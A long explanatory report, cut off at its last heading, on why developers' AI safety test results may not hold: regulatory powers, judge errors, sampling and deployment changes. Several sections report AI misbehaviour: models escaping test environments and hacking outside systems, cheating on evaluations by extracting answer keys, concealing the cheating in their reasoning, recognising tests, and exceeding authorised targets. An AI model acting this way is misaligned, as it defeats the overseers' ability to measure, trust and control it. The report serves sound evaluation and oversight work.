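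Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the information it has requested is not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The Office can require access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. So the EU could order the re-run of Model M's test that no customer had a reason to pay for. It could also order a replication using new exercises and a version of the model trained not to refuse.

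The Commission began by sending companies requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. In one set, the Commission asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information", although Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding. If the answers are insufficient, one of the next steps is an evaluation under Article 92.

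The companies answered, and the Office was analysing their replies in November, according to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). By then the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents that summer in which some of their models had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked an overall picture. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

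The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open in December or January. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests for information so far, which suggests it had not yet used Article 92 against either company.

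The Commission may also face a dispute over whether the Act applies to these incidents, because it generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that experts doubt the Act covers the incidents, while a Commission official thinks it can if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market.

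Using Article 92 takes people and equipment as well as legal authority. The evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It can draw on a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, and a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it need not rely only on what developers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on placing independent evaluators inside companies with employee-like access.

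Under Article 89, a downstream developer such as the homework company can complain to the AI Office that an upstream developer has broken the rules, for instance by withholding documentation it owed the company. According to Mondaq, a well-supported complaint can give the Office a factual basis for opening an inquiry.

### California, New York and federal buyers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. The company can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted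 version for five years.

The company also writes a regular summary, which the public doesn't see, for the state's Office of Emergency Services. It covers the company's assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The law lets the company release a model without anyone's approval and gives the state no power to test it. The attorney general can sue over missing reports or materially false statements, so the published results mostly serve as statements the state can later hold the company to. To prove that a number was false, the state would probably need internal records, a whistleblower or someone else's test.

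New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to keep records of their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act relies mainly on published safety frameworks and developers' own summaries of their assessments, so regulators in New York, like those in California, will mostly read results that developers produced. The act also requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

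Federal agencies encounter these results when deciding whether to buy and use AI products. An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires agencies to test "high-impact" uses of AI before deployment, such as uses that affect people's rights or safety. An agency without access to the underlying model can query the service and observe the answers, or it can choose the test data and have the supplier run the test and return the results. For language models, a December 2025 memo, M-26-04, has agencies collect documents from the supplier, such as an acceptable use policy and a model or system card. That memo concerns political neutrality and factual accuracy, so a supplier could satisfy it without saying much about dangerous capabilities. An agency can still test its own planned use of the product, much as the homework company can.

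### Government testers in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for dangerous capabilities. Neither can compel a developer to hand over an unreleased model, so they rely on agreements with the companies. They can download and test open models without permission, as CAISI did in 2025 with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

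The UK government put £100 million into the taskforce that became the British institute in 2023, while Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in the 2024 budget. These sums are old and cover different things, but they partly explain why the British institute could build a larger testing programme. It says it has more than 100 technical staff. CAISI is part of NIST and can draw on other federal agencies for classified expertise that few developers have, in areas such as nuclear weapons.

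The EU is in almost the opposite position to Britain, with a legal right to access but less practice in using it. By May 2026, the British institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos model directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times and still could not say whether it would get access, though OpenAI had offered it access to another model. The EU's cybersecurity agency later got access to a successor, Mythos 5, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Most of this happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August, so the Commission may do better now.

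### Whether to leave the testing to developers

The best argument for relying on developers is that they already have what a tester needs: the unreleased versions, the logs, and engineers who know how to get the most out of the model. They can start testing during training, months before an authority could. An authority that waits three months for access may be testing a model that the developer is about to replace. Giving governments copies of a dangerous model, or privileged access to it, also creates more places from which someone could steal it.

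By a rough estimate, the EU unit's 36 people could repeat a fair amount of what developers do, but not all of it. The Code treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations, and it requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. With four people on each evaluation, the unit could run nine at a time and a little over 100 a year, enough to evaluate each risk once for about 27 models. This assumes that nobody in the unit does anything else and that access is never late.

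The first objection to relying on developers is that the company that loses money if a release is delayed also chooses the tests, the pass mark and when to stop testing. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports a related complaint in an open letter to EU leaders. The letter's signatories argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. Her remarks weaken the argument for relying on developers because of their access, since a developer can have every log and still miss what is in them.

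The arguments for developers are mostly reasons to let them run the tests, and are much weaker as reasons for an authority never to run one itself. Developers could keep doing most of the testing while the authority repeated a small share of it, without telling them in advance which tests it would repeat. The EU has the legal power to do this, but California and New York would need new laws or the developers' consent. If the AI Office can run only a few tests, it should probably start with the safe reference models, because a mistake about one of them carries over to every model a developer has compared with it.

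## How honest tests produce wrong numbers

Model M's developer could run its test carefully, report every figure truthfully, and still be wrong about the 1%. The judge may misread answers, or the rule for counting failures may measure something other than harm. In a hacking test, the model may find the answer key instead of doing the exercise. An outsider who re-ran the developer's tests would catch some of these errors but reproduce the rest.

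### Mistakes by the judge

A judge can miss a harmful answer or flag a harmless one. Its *sensitivity* is the share of harmful answers that it marks as harmful, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless answers that it marks as harmless. If the true harmful-response rate is *p*, the judge will report

observed rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*).

The first part is the harm the judge caught and the second is its false alarms. Solving for *p* gives the correction:

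true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose Model M's judge has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.998. The reported 1% then implies a true rate of 0.008 / 0.498, or about 1.6%. In this case, Model M gave 16 harmful answers. The judge found eight of them and wrongly flagged two harmless ones.

A second judge, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.97, would find 14 of the 16 harmful answers. It would also flag about 30 of the 984 harmless ones, and so report a rate of about 4.4%. That is further from the true rate of 1.6%, even though this judge is much better at spotting harm. When nearly all answers are harmless, false alarms can outnumber the real cases even if the false-alarm rate is small. If the second judge had scored an identical model, a buyer comparing the two results would think Model M was four times safer.

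To use the correction, the developer needs people to label some answers that the judge has also scored. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from these labeled answers, called a calibration set. It notes that model-judged evaluations typically report a single figure with no confidence interval, and it builds intervals that reflect uncertainty in both the test and the calibration set.

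The calibration set can matter more than the test. Suppose the developer had people check 500 harmless answers and found that the judge had wrongly flagged one. That gives a specificity of 0.998, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.989 to almost 1. At the bottom of that range, false alarms could account for all ten of Model M's "harmful" answers. At the top, the true rate of harmful answers would be about 2%.

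*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected figures become unstable when the judge is poor. If the judge is barely better than guessing, the denominator of the correction formula is close to zero, so a tiny change in the observed rate changes the corrected figure a lot. The paper also says that developers need to justify using one calibration for several models.

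A judge's error rate can change with the style of the answers. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues showed this in *Know Thy Judge* (2025) with four openly available judges. They had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, in other styles without changing the substance. Human verdicts on the new versions matched the original ones at least 99% of the time. But when the answers read like stories, the judge built for the HarmBench test missed 18 of the 50 harmful ones (36%), up from six (12%). Two of the other judges also missed more, while the fourth missed slightly fewer. So if Model M tends to answer in narrative form, it could get a lower harmful-response rate than an equally harmful model that writes in lists.

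*A Coin Flip for Safety* looked at harder material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used answers from four open models, mostly from attempts to get round their safeguards. An automatic judge first picked out the answers it considered harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of those. They found 1,437 harmful, about 22%, so nearly four in five of the judge's alarms were false. (The paper prints 78% beside that count, but the count itself fits its other figures.)

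The researchers then tested four other judges on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would score 50%. On average, the judges scored only slightly higher. HarmBench's judge correctly classified 45% of one model's answers to plain requests and 58% of another's.

These results don't mean that judges score ordinary safety tests at random, because people labelled only answers that one judge had already flagged. That sample leaves out most of the plain refusals that fill a normal test, which judges usually get right. The audit also doesn't show how many harmful answers the first judge missed, and misses are the bigger worry when the rate is as low as Model M's.

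Even without human labels, disagreements between judges indicate how much a result depends on the choice of judge. In *Position*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) ran two popular judges on more than five million answers. The gap between their verdicts reached 25% for some test methods and 24% for some models. They recommend that anyone testing a new method have people check about 100 answers, a small task that helps show whether the judge still works.

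### Chance

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and comply the next time. Larsen found that the verdict changed for 18% to 28% of prompts, based on 70,080 answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. These models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, and Larsen leaves open whether verdicts change as often with larger models.

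The share of prompts that change verdict also depends on how many verdicts the judge can choose from. Across the four models, 24.9% of prompts changed verdict at least once when the judge could choose between refusal, partial answer and full compliance. The figure falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as harmful, and to 11.4% if they count as refusals, as in Model M's test.

Some of the remaining changes came from the judge. For 154 prompts, Qwen 2.5 produced identical text five times at the lowest randomness setting, but the judge still gave mixed verdicts on nine of them. With Llama, this happened for one of 643 prompts.

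Verdicts can flip on many prompts without moving the total much, because some flip towards harmful while others flip back. If prompt *i* draws a harmful answer with probability *p*ᵢ, and the answers are independent, the number of harmful answers in a re-run has a standard deviation of

√(Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)).

If ten of 1,000 prompts always draw a harmful answer and the rest never do, every re-run will produce ten harmful answers. If each prompt instead has a 1% chance of drawing one, the number will vary between re-runs with a standard deviation of about 3.1, so most re-runs will produce between 4 and 16. Asking each prompt several times and averaging the results reduces this spread.

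Running each prompt more times doesn't make up for having too few prompts. Beyer and colleagues report that common safety test sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that a model that fails on 75 of 150 has a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. Even a model that gave no harmful answers to 150 prompts could have a true rate of up to about 2.4%, more than twice Model M's reported rate. Beyer and colleagues accept that small sets are cheaper and can be enough when the difference between two systems is large, but a buyer choosing between rates of 1% and 2% needs more prompts.

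Testers can also direct their effort more selectively. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has released optstop, a free tool that keeps a test running where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

### What the tester counts as a failure

The simplest way to score a safety test is to search each answer for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and count everything else as harmful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared this rule with two others, using 50 harmful requests and three small open models. The alternatives were a classifier trained on human preferences and a language model that graded how specific and convincing each answer was and gave refusals zero.

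For one test method, the phrase search counted 144 of 150 cases as failures, or 96.0%. The classifier counted 94, and the graded scoring counted only four, or 2.7%. The researchers looked at 50 of the answers and found that 31 merely restated the request. Such answers contain no refusal, but they don't help anyone do harm.

Graded scoring isn't always the strictest rule about what counts as a failure. For another test method, it counted 56 failures out of 150 where the classifier counted none. The disagreement alone doesn't show which rule is right.

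The scoring rule also affects how much repeated attempts raise the failure rate. When Llama 2 7B answered each of the 50 requests once, the failure rate was 0% under all three rules. Nguyen and colleagues then asked each unchanged request 100 times and counted the request as a failure if any of its answers failed. The rate rose to 100% with the phrase search, 80% with the classifier and 50% with graded scoring. In an informal check by hand, it was about 42%.

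Repeated attempts brought out real failures, but they also gave each scoring method 100 chances per prompt to wrongly flag a harmless answer. The first of Model M's two judges wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless answers. If its mistakes are independent, a model that never gave a harmful answer would seem to fail on about 18% of prompts after 100 tries each. With the second judge, it would seem to fail on about 95%.

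Nguyen and colleagues used old, small models, did not repeat the whole experiment, and did not claim that the differences were statistically significant. The gap between 96.0% and 2.7% is too wide to be due to chance, but the sizes of the smaller gaps may differ in other settings.

Less visible settings can also change a result. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated test on Llama 3.1 8B in several ways that a competent researcher might choose, varying details such as how the software formats the conversation. The measured failure rate ranged from 71% to 85%.

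### Models that cheat on the test

In a capability test, a model sometimes gets the right answer in a way the tester meant to rule out. METR (2026) found this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in others its submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same software.

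METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains this as the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half of the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with the runs in which the model cheated:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
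|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

When a model cheats on a task, as when it refuses one, the test doesn't measure its skill at that task. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's skill, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success treats finding a loophole as doing the work. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

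METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. That conclusion may well be right, but METR relied partly on the developer's own numbers to reach it, even though its test was independent.

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked had tried to cheat on its hacking tests without being prompted. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems outside the exercise. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for the five models, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not consistently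 cheat more often, and AISI thinks how developers train a model has a large influence.

These are rates of attempts, so they don't show how much cheating raised any score. They are also lower bounds, because AISI used a language model to look for cheating and it may have missed some. For its published capability results, AISI also has people read the transcripts, and it believes no successful cheating has gone undetected. A tester who looked only at the final scores would not have these checks. If Model M had cheated on two of the five hacking exercises it solved, counting those two as failures would lower its score from 10% to 6%.

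Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for reading the logs. The models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half of the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of the cases where it cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of cheating in 40% of its cases.

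A tester's mistake can make things worse. AISI accidentally made one exercise impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. That set off a security alert but did no damage.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because something in the prompt or the surroundings looks like a test. Suppose Model M recognises 80% of the developer's prompts as test questions and never answers those harmfully. If it gives harmful answers to 5% of the others, the developer will measure a harmful answer rate of 1%. Users whose requests don't look like test questions will get harmful answers 5% of the time.

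Those percentages are invented, and METR does not estimate how large the effect was for GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports "substantial situational awareness" and says that the model reasoned about the evaluation environment. This is evidence that a model can notice the test, which this kind of error requires, but it doesn't prove that the error happened. Beyer and colleagues raise the same worry, citing a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which a model adjusted its answers after reading a fictitious description of its situation.

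If models get better at avoiding detection, cleaner results could become harder to interpret. METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour, because OpenAI had detected incidents and reported them. It says it could be more concerned about a future model that misbehaved much less, since training might have taught that model to hide its misbehaviour. METR doubts that an ordinary pre-release test could show whether such a model was behaving better or avoiding detection, because finding out takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

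### Weak definitions

A test can also measure something other than what its name suggests. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 specialists reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from conference papers published between 2018 and 2024. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

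The reviewers also found that just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or any statistical test to compare results. In the other 84%, readers could see that one model had scored higher than another but couldn't tell whether the difference was due to chance.

A safety test's score depends partly on how the test defines harm. Larsen's prompts included 112 requests involving copyrighted material, which drew full compliance 45.9% of the time. A developer who counts reproducing song lyrics as harmful will report a much higher rate of harmful responses than one who leaves such requests out, even if their models behave identically. Neither developer has made a mistake, but a school district that reads "harmful responses" probably isn't thinking of copyright.

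The review is a better guide to academic benchmarks than to system cards. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks it covered, about 36, tested alignment, the category that includes harmlessness. Bean and colleagues also acknowledge leaving out tests that companies released without peer review. When two specialists reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the percentages are somewhat imprecise. Still, developers often borrow academic benchmarks, and their evaluations then have the same weaknesses.

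### Which errors a re-run would expose

A re-run repeats any error in the prompts, settings or judge, but other checks can reach most of those.

| Source of error | What a re-run would do | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Miscount, or a setting missing from the write-up | Usually expose it | Reading the code and logs |
| Luck in the model's answers | Expose it, given enough tries | More tries per prompt |
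| Luck in the choice of prompts | Repeat it | New prompts from the same pool |
| Consistent mistakes by the judge | Repeat them | People labelling a sample of answers |
| A misleading scoring rule | Repeat it | Rescoring the saved answers |
| Undetected cheating | Often repeat it | People reading the transcripts |
| Recognition of the test | Probably repeat it | Records of real use, or access to internal systems |
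| A weak definition | Repeat it | A replication with independently built materials |

Cheating is hard to classify because it varies with the wording of the task. An outside evaluator whose tasks have the same loophole and who uses the same automatic scoring may well get the same inflated score. Either the evaluator or the developer's staff would probably spot the problem by reading the transcripts.

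An outsider who replaces one automatic judge with another may not uncover the first judge's errors, because the new judge may make the same ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which several judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong by human standards. When every other judge had misread an answer, the remaining one could be right as little as 17% of the time.

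Using a different judge can also make an honest developer look dishonest. An outsider who used the second of Model M's two judges would report about 44 harmful answers where the developer had reported ten, and might suspect the developer of hiding the rest. Running both judges on the same saved answers would show that the difference came from the judges, and human labels would show that the true number was about 16.

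How reassuring a matching re-run is depends on where errors tend to occur. Suppose a published result has a 5% chance of a material error. If a re-run would expose 80% of such errors and never raise a false alarm, a matching result lowers that chance to about 1%. If most errors lie in the judge, the prompts or the definition, a re-run might expose only 30% of them, and a matching result would lower the chance only to about 3.6%.

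## Why a correct result may not describe the deployed system

Even if an outsider re-ran Model M's test, people checked the judge's verdicts, and nobody found a mistake, the 1% would still apply to only one *configuration*: the March version, on the developer's servers, with the developer's safeguards on and no tools. A company that builds on Model M will change some of these, and its suppliers may change others without telling it.

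### The software around the model

A model takes a test through a program called a *harness*, which sends it the questions, controls how much of its earlier work it can see, and records its answers. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs AI tests, showed how much the harness can affect a score when it published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026. The test, ARC-AGI-3, measures capability rather than safety and consists of small games without instructions.

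With ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to carry forward from one move to the next, and its best score was 62.7%. A second harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. With that one, its best score was 99.9%. The two best scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives the scores level by level:

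| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Many readers lost track of which harness produced which score. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used a different, standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. In July, OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that Sol scored far higher with a harness that kept its reasoning.

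A low score on a dangerous skill could also depend on the harness. Model M solved 10% of its hacking exercises with the developer's harness, and a customer with a better harness might get it to solve many more.

### Fine-tuning the homework helper

Suppose Model M's developer lets customers train the model further on its servers and download the result, and the homework company does this with 15,000 tutoring conversations. This *fine-tuning* adjusts the model's parameters, or weights. The model's refusals also depend on those weights, so training on harmless material can weaken the refusals.

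Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on general questions and answers that contained nothing about safety, then sent them 440 harmful requests. Every fine-tuned model complied with substantially more of the requests than its original version had. The size of the increase depended partly on the random seed used in training. In the most extreme case, copies of one model trained on the same data with the same settings but different seeds complied with anywhere from 73% to 82% of the requests.

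The content of the training data mattered more than the training process. When the researchers trained a model on its own answers to the same questions, it became only slightly more harmful. GPT-4o-mini became less harmful after they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's interface, probably because OpenAI adds safeguards there. OpenAI also flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because some of the test prompts were requests for it.

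The 1% rate was measured before the company fine-tuned the model, so it is weak evidence about the model the company now has. If the rate has risen to 4%, the 20,000 bad requests that students send each month will get about 800 harmful answers instead of 200.

The company can restore much of the support for the 1% figure by sending the same harmful prompts to the original and the fine-tuned model and having one judge score both. If the two rates are close, the company has a reason to apply the 1% figure to the fine-tuned model. It doesn't need the developer's private prompts, because it is measuring the difference between the two models.

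A safety evaluation should break its results down by subject. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmful advice changed some kinds of behaviour so much more than others that a single overall score would have missed the change. Using more than one set of prompts would also help, because two sets can give conflicting results for the same fine-tuned model, as they did in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*.

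### Adding a search tool

The company then lets the homework helper search the web, with a system prompt that tells it to look things up and summarise them for students. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that models refused less often on all four of its benchmarks once they could retrieve outside information. The paper suggests that instructions such as "search the web" push a model towards finishing the task instead of judging whether it should. Adding safety instructions usually reversed only part of the drop in refusals. One of the benchmarks tests for social bias, where an answer can be harmless, so fewer refusals do not always mean more harm.

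*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the change in how models refuse appears as soon as the tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it. The models still carried substantial information about whether a request was harmful, but they turned it into refusals differently. The company could therefore miss much of the change if it checked only conversations in which the model searches.

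Search results are also long and cost money to process, so some systems convert long text into a more compact form before the model reads it. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) tested this on several models. With one method, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 96.15% to 36.54%. With another, Llama 2 7B's fell only from 97.44% to 85.9%. The models still refused almost no harmless prompts, so a company that tried out the feature with ordinary homework questions would not have noticed the change.

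The developer tested Model M without tools, so the 1% result now supports little more than choosing Model M as a starting point. The company should repeat its comparison using the finished system prompt, once without the search tool, once with the tool available, and once with search results already in the conversation. If it plans to compress the search results, it should test with compression on.

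### Moving to a cheaper host

A few months later, the company moves its fine-tuned model to a host that charges half as much. The host saves money partly by *quantization*, storing each weight with fewer bits. This rounds the weights, which can change how the model behaves.

Companies often check a compressed model by looking at the quality of its writing. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested that shortcut on 45 compressed copies of six small models. In nine of the copies, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while a standard measure of text quality stayed within two points of the baseline or improved. Seven of the nine were among the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, two common methods that store each weight in four bits. The three lightest levels of compression tested changed refusal rates by less than three points.

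The number of bits alone does not reliably predict how compression will affect a model's behavior. Another four-bit format, Q4_K_M, also changed refusals by less than three points, although one of the six models compressed that way failed Kadadekar's wider set of checks. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can strengthen refusals as well as weaken them, and that moderate four-bit compression sometimes preserves a model's trustworthiness. Kadadekar's models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may withstand compression better or worse.

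The serving software can change a model's answers even when the weights are identical. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same models on the same hardware with six different programs. Some programs had hidden defaults, such as an extra marker at the start of the prompt or a penalty for repeating words. Others did the arithmetic in a different order, which caused tiny rounding differences. Such a difference can change one word, and every later word depends on the ones before it. The success rate of attacks on the safeguards of a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 varied by 8.9 points across the programs, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attacks consistently.

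Customers can't learn most details of a deployment from the model's name. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted 23 providers of DeepSeek-V3.1 in a sample from late 2025. They note that hosts can compress the same model differently and put different safety software around it, though they did not measure the effect on safety.

After users complained about odd test scores, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open model Kimi K2, compared its own service with other hosts. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* calls the differences "widespread" and traces many of the early complaints to wrong settings for how the model picks its words. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes one case. On Moonshot's service, Kimi K2 made 1,286 calls to outside tools with no format errors. When an engineer ran it with vLLM, a free serving program,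 only 218 calls succeeded. The main cause was that the marker that should have opened the model's turn was missing, so the model often continued the user's text instead of replying. After several fixes, 1,007 of 1,325 calls succeeded.

These failures concern reliability, and that test did not measure harmful answers. But developers train models to refuse in the standard conversation format too, so a host that garbles the format could plausibly weaken refusals.

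### Safeguards that stay behind

Some of the remaining failures occurred because the model tried to call tools that the user's request did not include. Moonshot's service prevents such calls with a component called the Enforcer, which does not come with the downloadable Kimi K2 weights and had no equivalent in vLLM.

Many safety measures are also outside the weights. A developer may screen requests before they reach the model, screen answers before they reach the user, or add safety instructions in its own app, as Anthropic does on claude.ai. A customer who downloads the weights gets only the behaviour the developer trained into the model.

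Leaving safeguards out of a test can also make a product look worse than it is. When OpenAI announced Astra, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in a test "without production safeguards", against 0% for Astra. The 48% figure is weak evidence of how often Sol would do this with its safeguards on.

Model M's developer ran its test with a filter that blocked some harmful answers. Suppose the model gave 30 harmful answers to the 1,000 prompts and the filter stopped 20 of them, so the measured rate was 1%. On the new host, which has no filter, the rate would be 3% even if nothing else had changed.

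So after the move, the 1% is almost no evidence about the homework helper. Before switching, the company should save the old host's answers to a fixed set of harmful prompts, then send the same prompts to the new host and compare the answers. Moonshot's tool for checking tool calls works similarly. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, it replays Moonshot's own prompts on another host and compares the responses with the official ones. Moonshot's full set of checks takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, but a set of short harmful requests should need far less. If refusals have fallen, the company can try lighter compression or add its own filter, then run the prompts again.

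A developer that can run only one test should test the finished product. Testing after each change would also show which change did the damage.

### Updates that nobody announced

The product can change even if the company does nothing, because the model's provider can replace the weights, safety rules or serving software behind an unchanged web address, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) explains. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked for such changes by sending hourly requests to 189 model services for more than four months. It compared the probabilities that the models gave to possible next words and found 37 suspected changes in 29 of the services. The study had no independent record of what the providers had done, and a shift in probabilities doesn't show that a model became less safe.

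An update may be well meant, unlike a developer's decision to test one model and release another, but it still means that the documents describe an earlier version of the model. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model named in compliance documents may not be the one customers are using. A regulator could then be reading an accurate report about a model that is no longer in service.

Comparing the overall rate before and after an update isn't enough. Suppose an update to Model M fixes eight of the ten prompts that drew harmful answers but breaks eight others. The rate is still 1%. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests whose outcome changes:

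*D* = Pr[outcome with the old version ≠ outcome with the new version].

Here *D* is 16 in 1,000, or 1.6%, and the company can read those 16 answers. Some outcomes will change by chance, so the company needs to run the prompts twice on the old version to learn how large *D* is when nothing has changed. It has to do this before the update, because the old version may not be available afterwards. *RADE* also recommends a fresh set of prompts each time. *D* doesn't count changes within a category, such as a harmful answer that becomes more detailed.

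### How much carries over

Upstream results can still be useful to someone who changes a model. Llama 3.1 8B resisted attacks whichever program served it, and light compression barely changed refusals in Kadadekar's tests. Rankings may be more stable than scores. In 19 of 20 comparisons by Pape and colleagues, changing the serving program left the order of the models the same, mostly because the gaps between them were large. Those were capability tests, but a company choosing between a model with a 1% harmful-response rate and one with 20% on the same test can probably trust the order too.

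Nobody can test every configuration either. Pape and colleagues found 200 serving programs and services. Combining these with five levels of compression and a search tool that is on or off gives 2,000 configurations. Testing each with 1,000 prompts would produce two million answers for one version of one model, not counting fine-tuned variants.

The homework company, however, runs only one of the 2,000, and it can afford to test that one. Because nobody can test everything, the upstream developer is excused from covering every use of its model, but a company that has fine-tuned the model and removed the filter is still responsible for checking its own product.

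The upstream developer could still make its result more useful to companies that change the model. Pape and colleagues recommend that test organisers, where feasible, run models with both a standard program and a fast commercial-style one and report the difference. Model M's developer could do that and also publish the rate with the filter off and with a search tool attached. Its customers would then know roughly how much the 1% rate would change under the modifications they are most likely to make.

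## What independent re-runs have found

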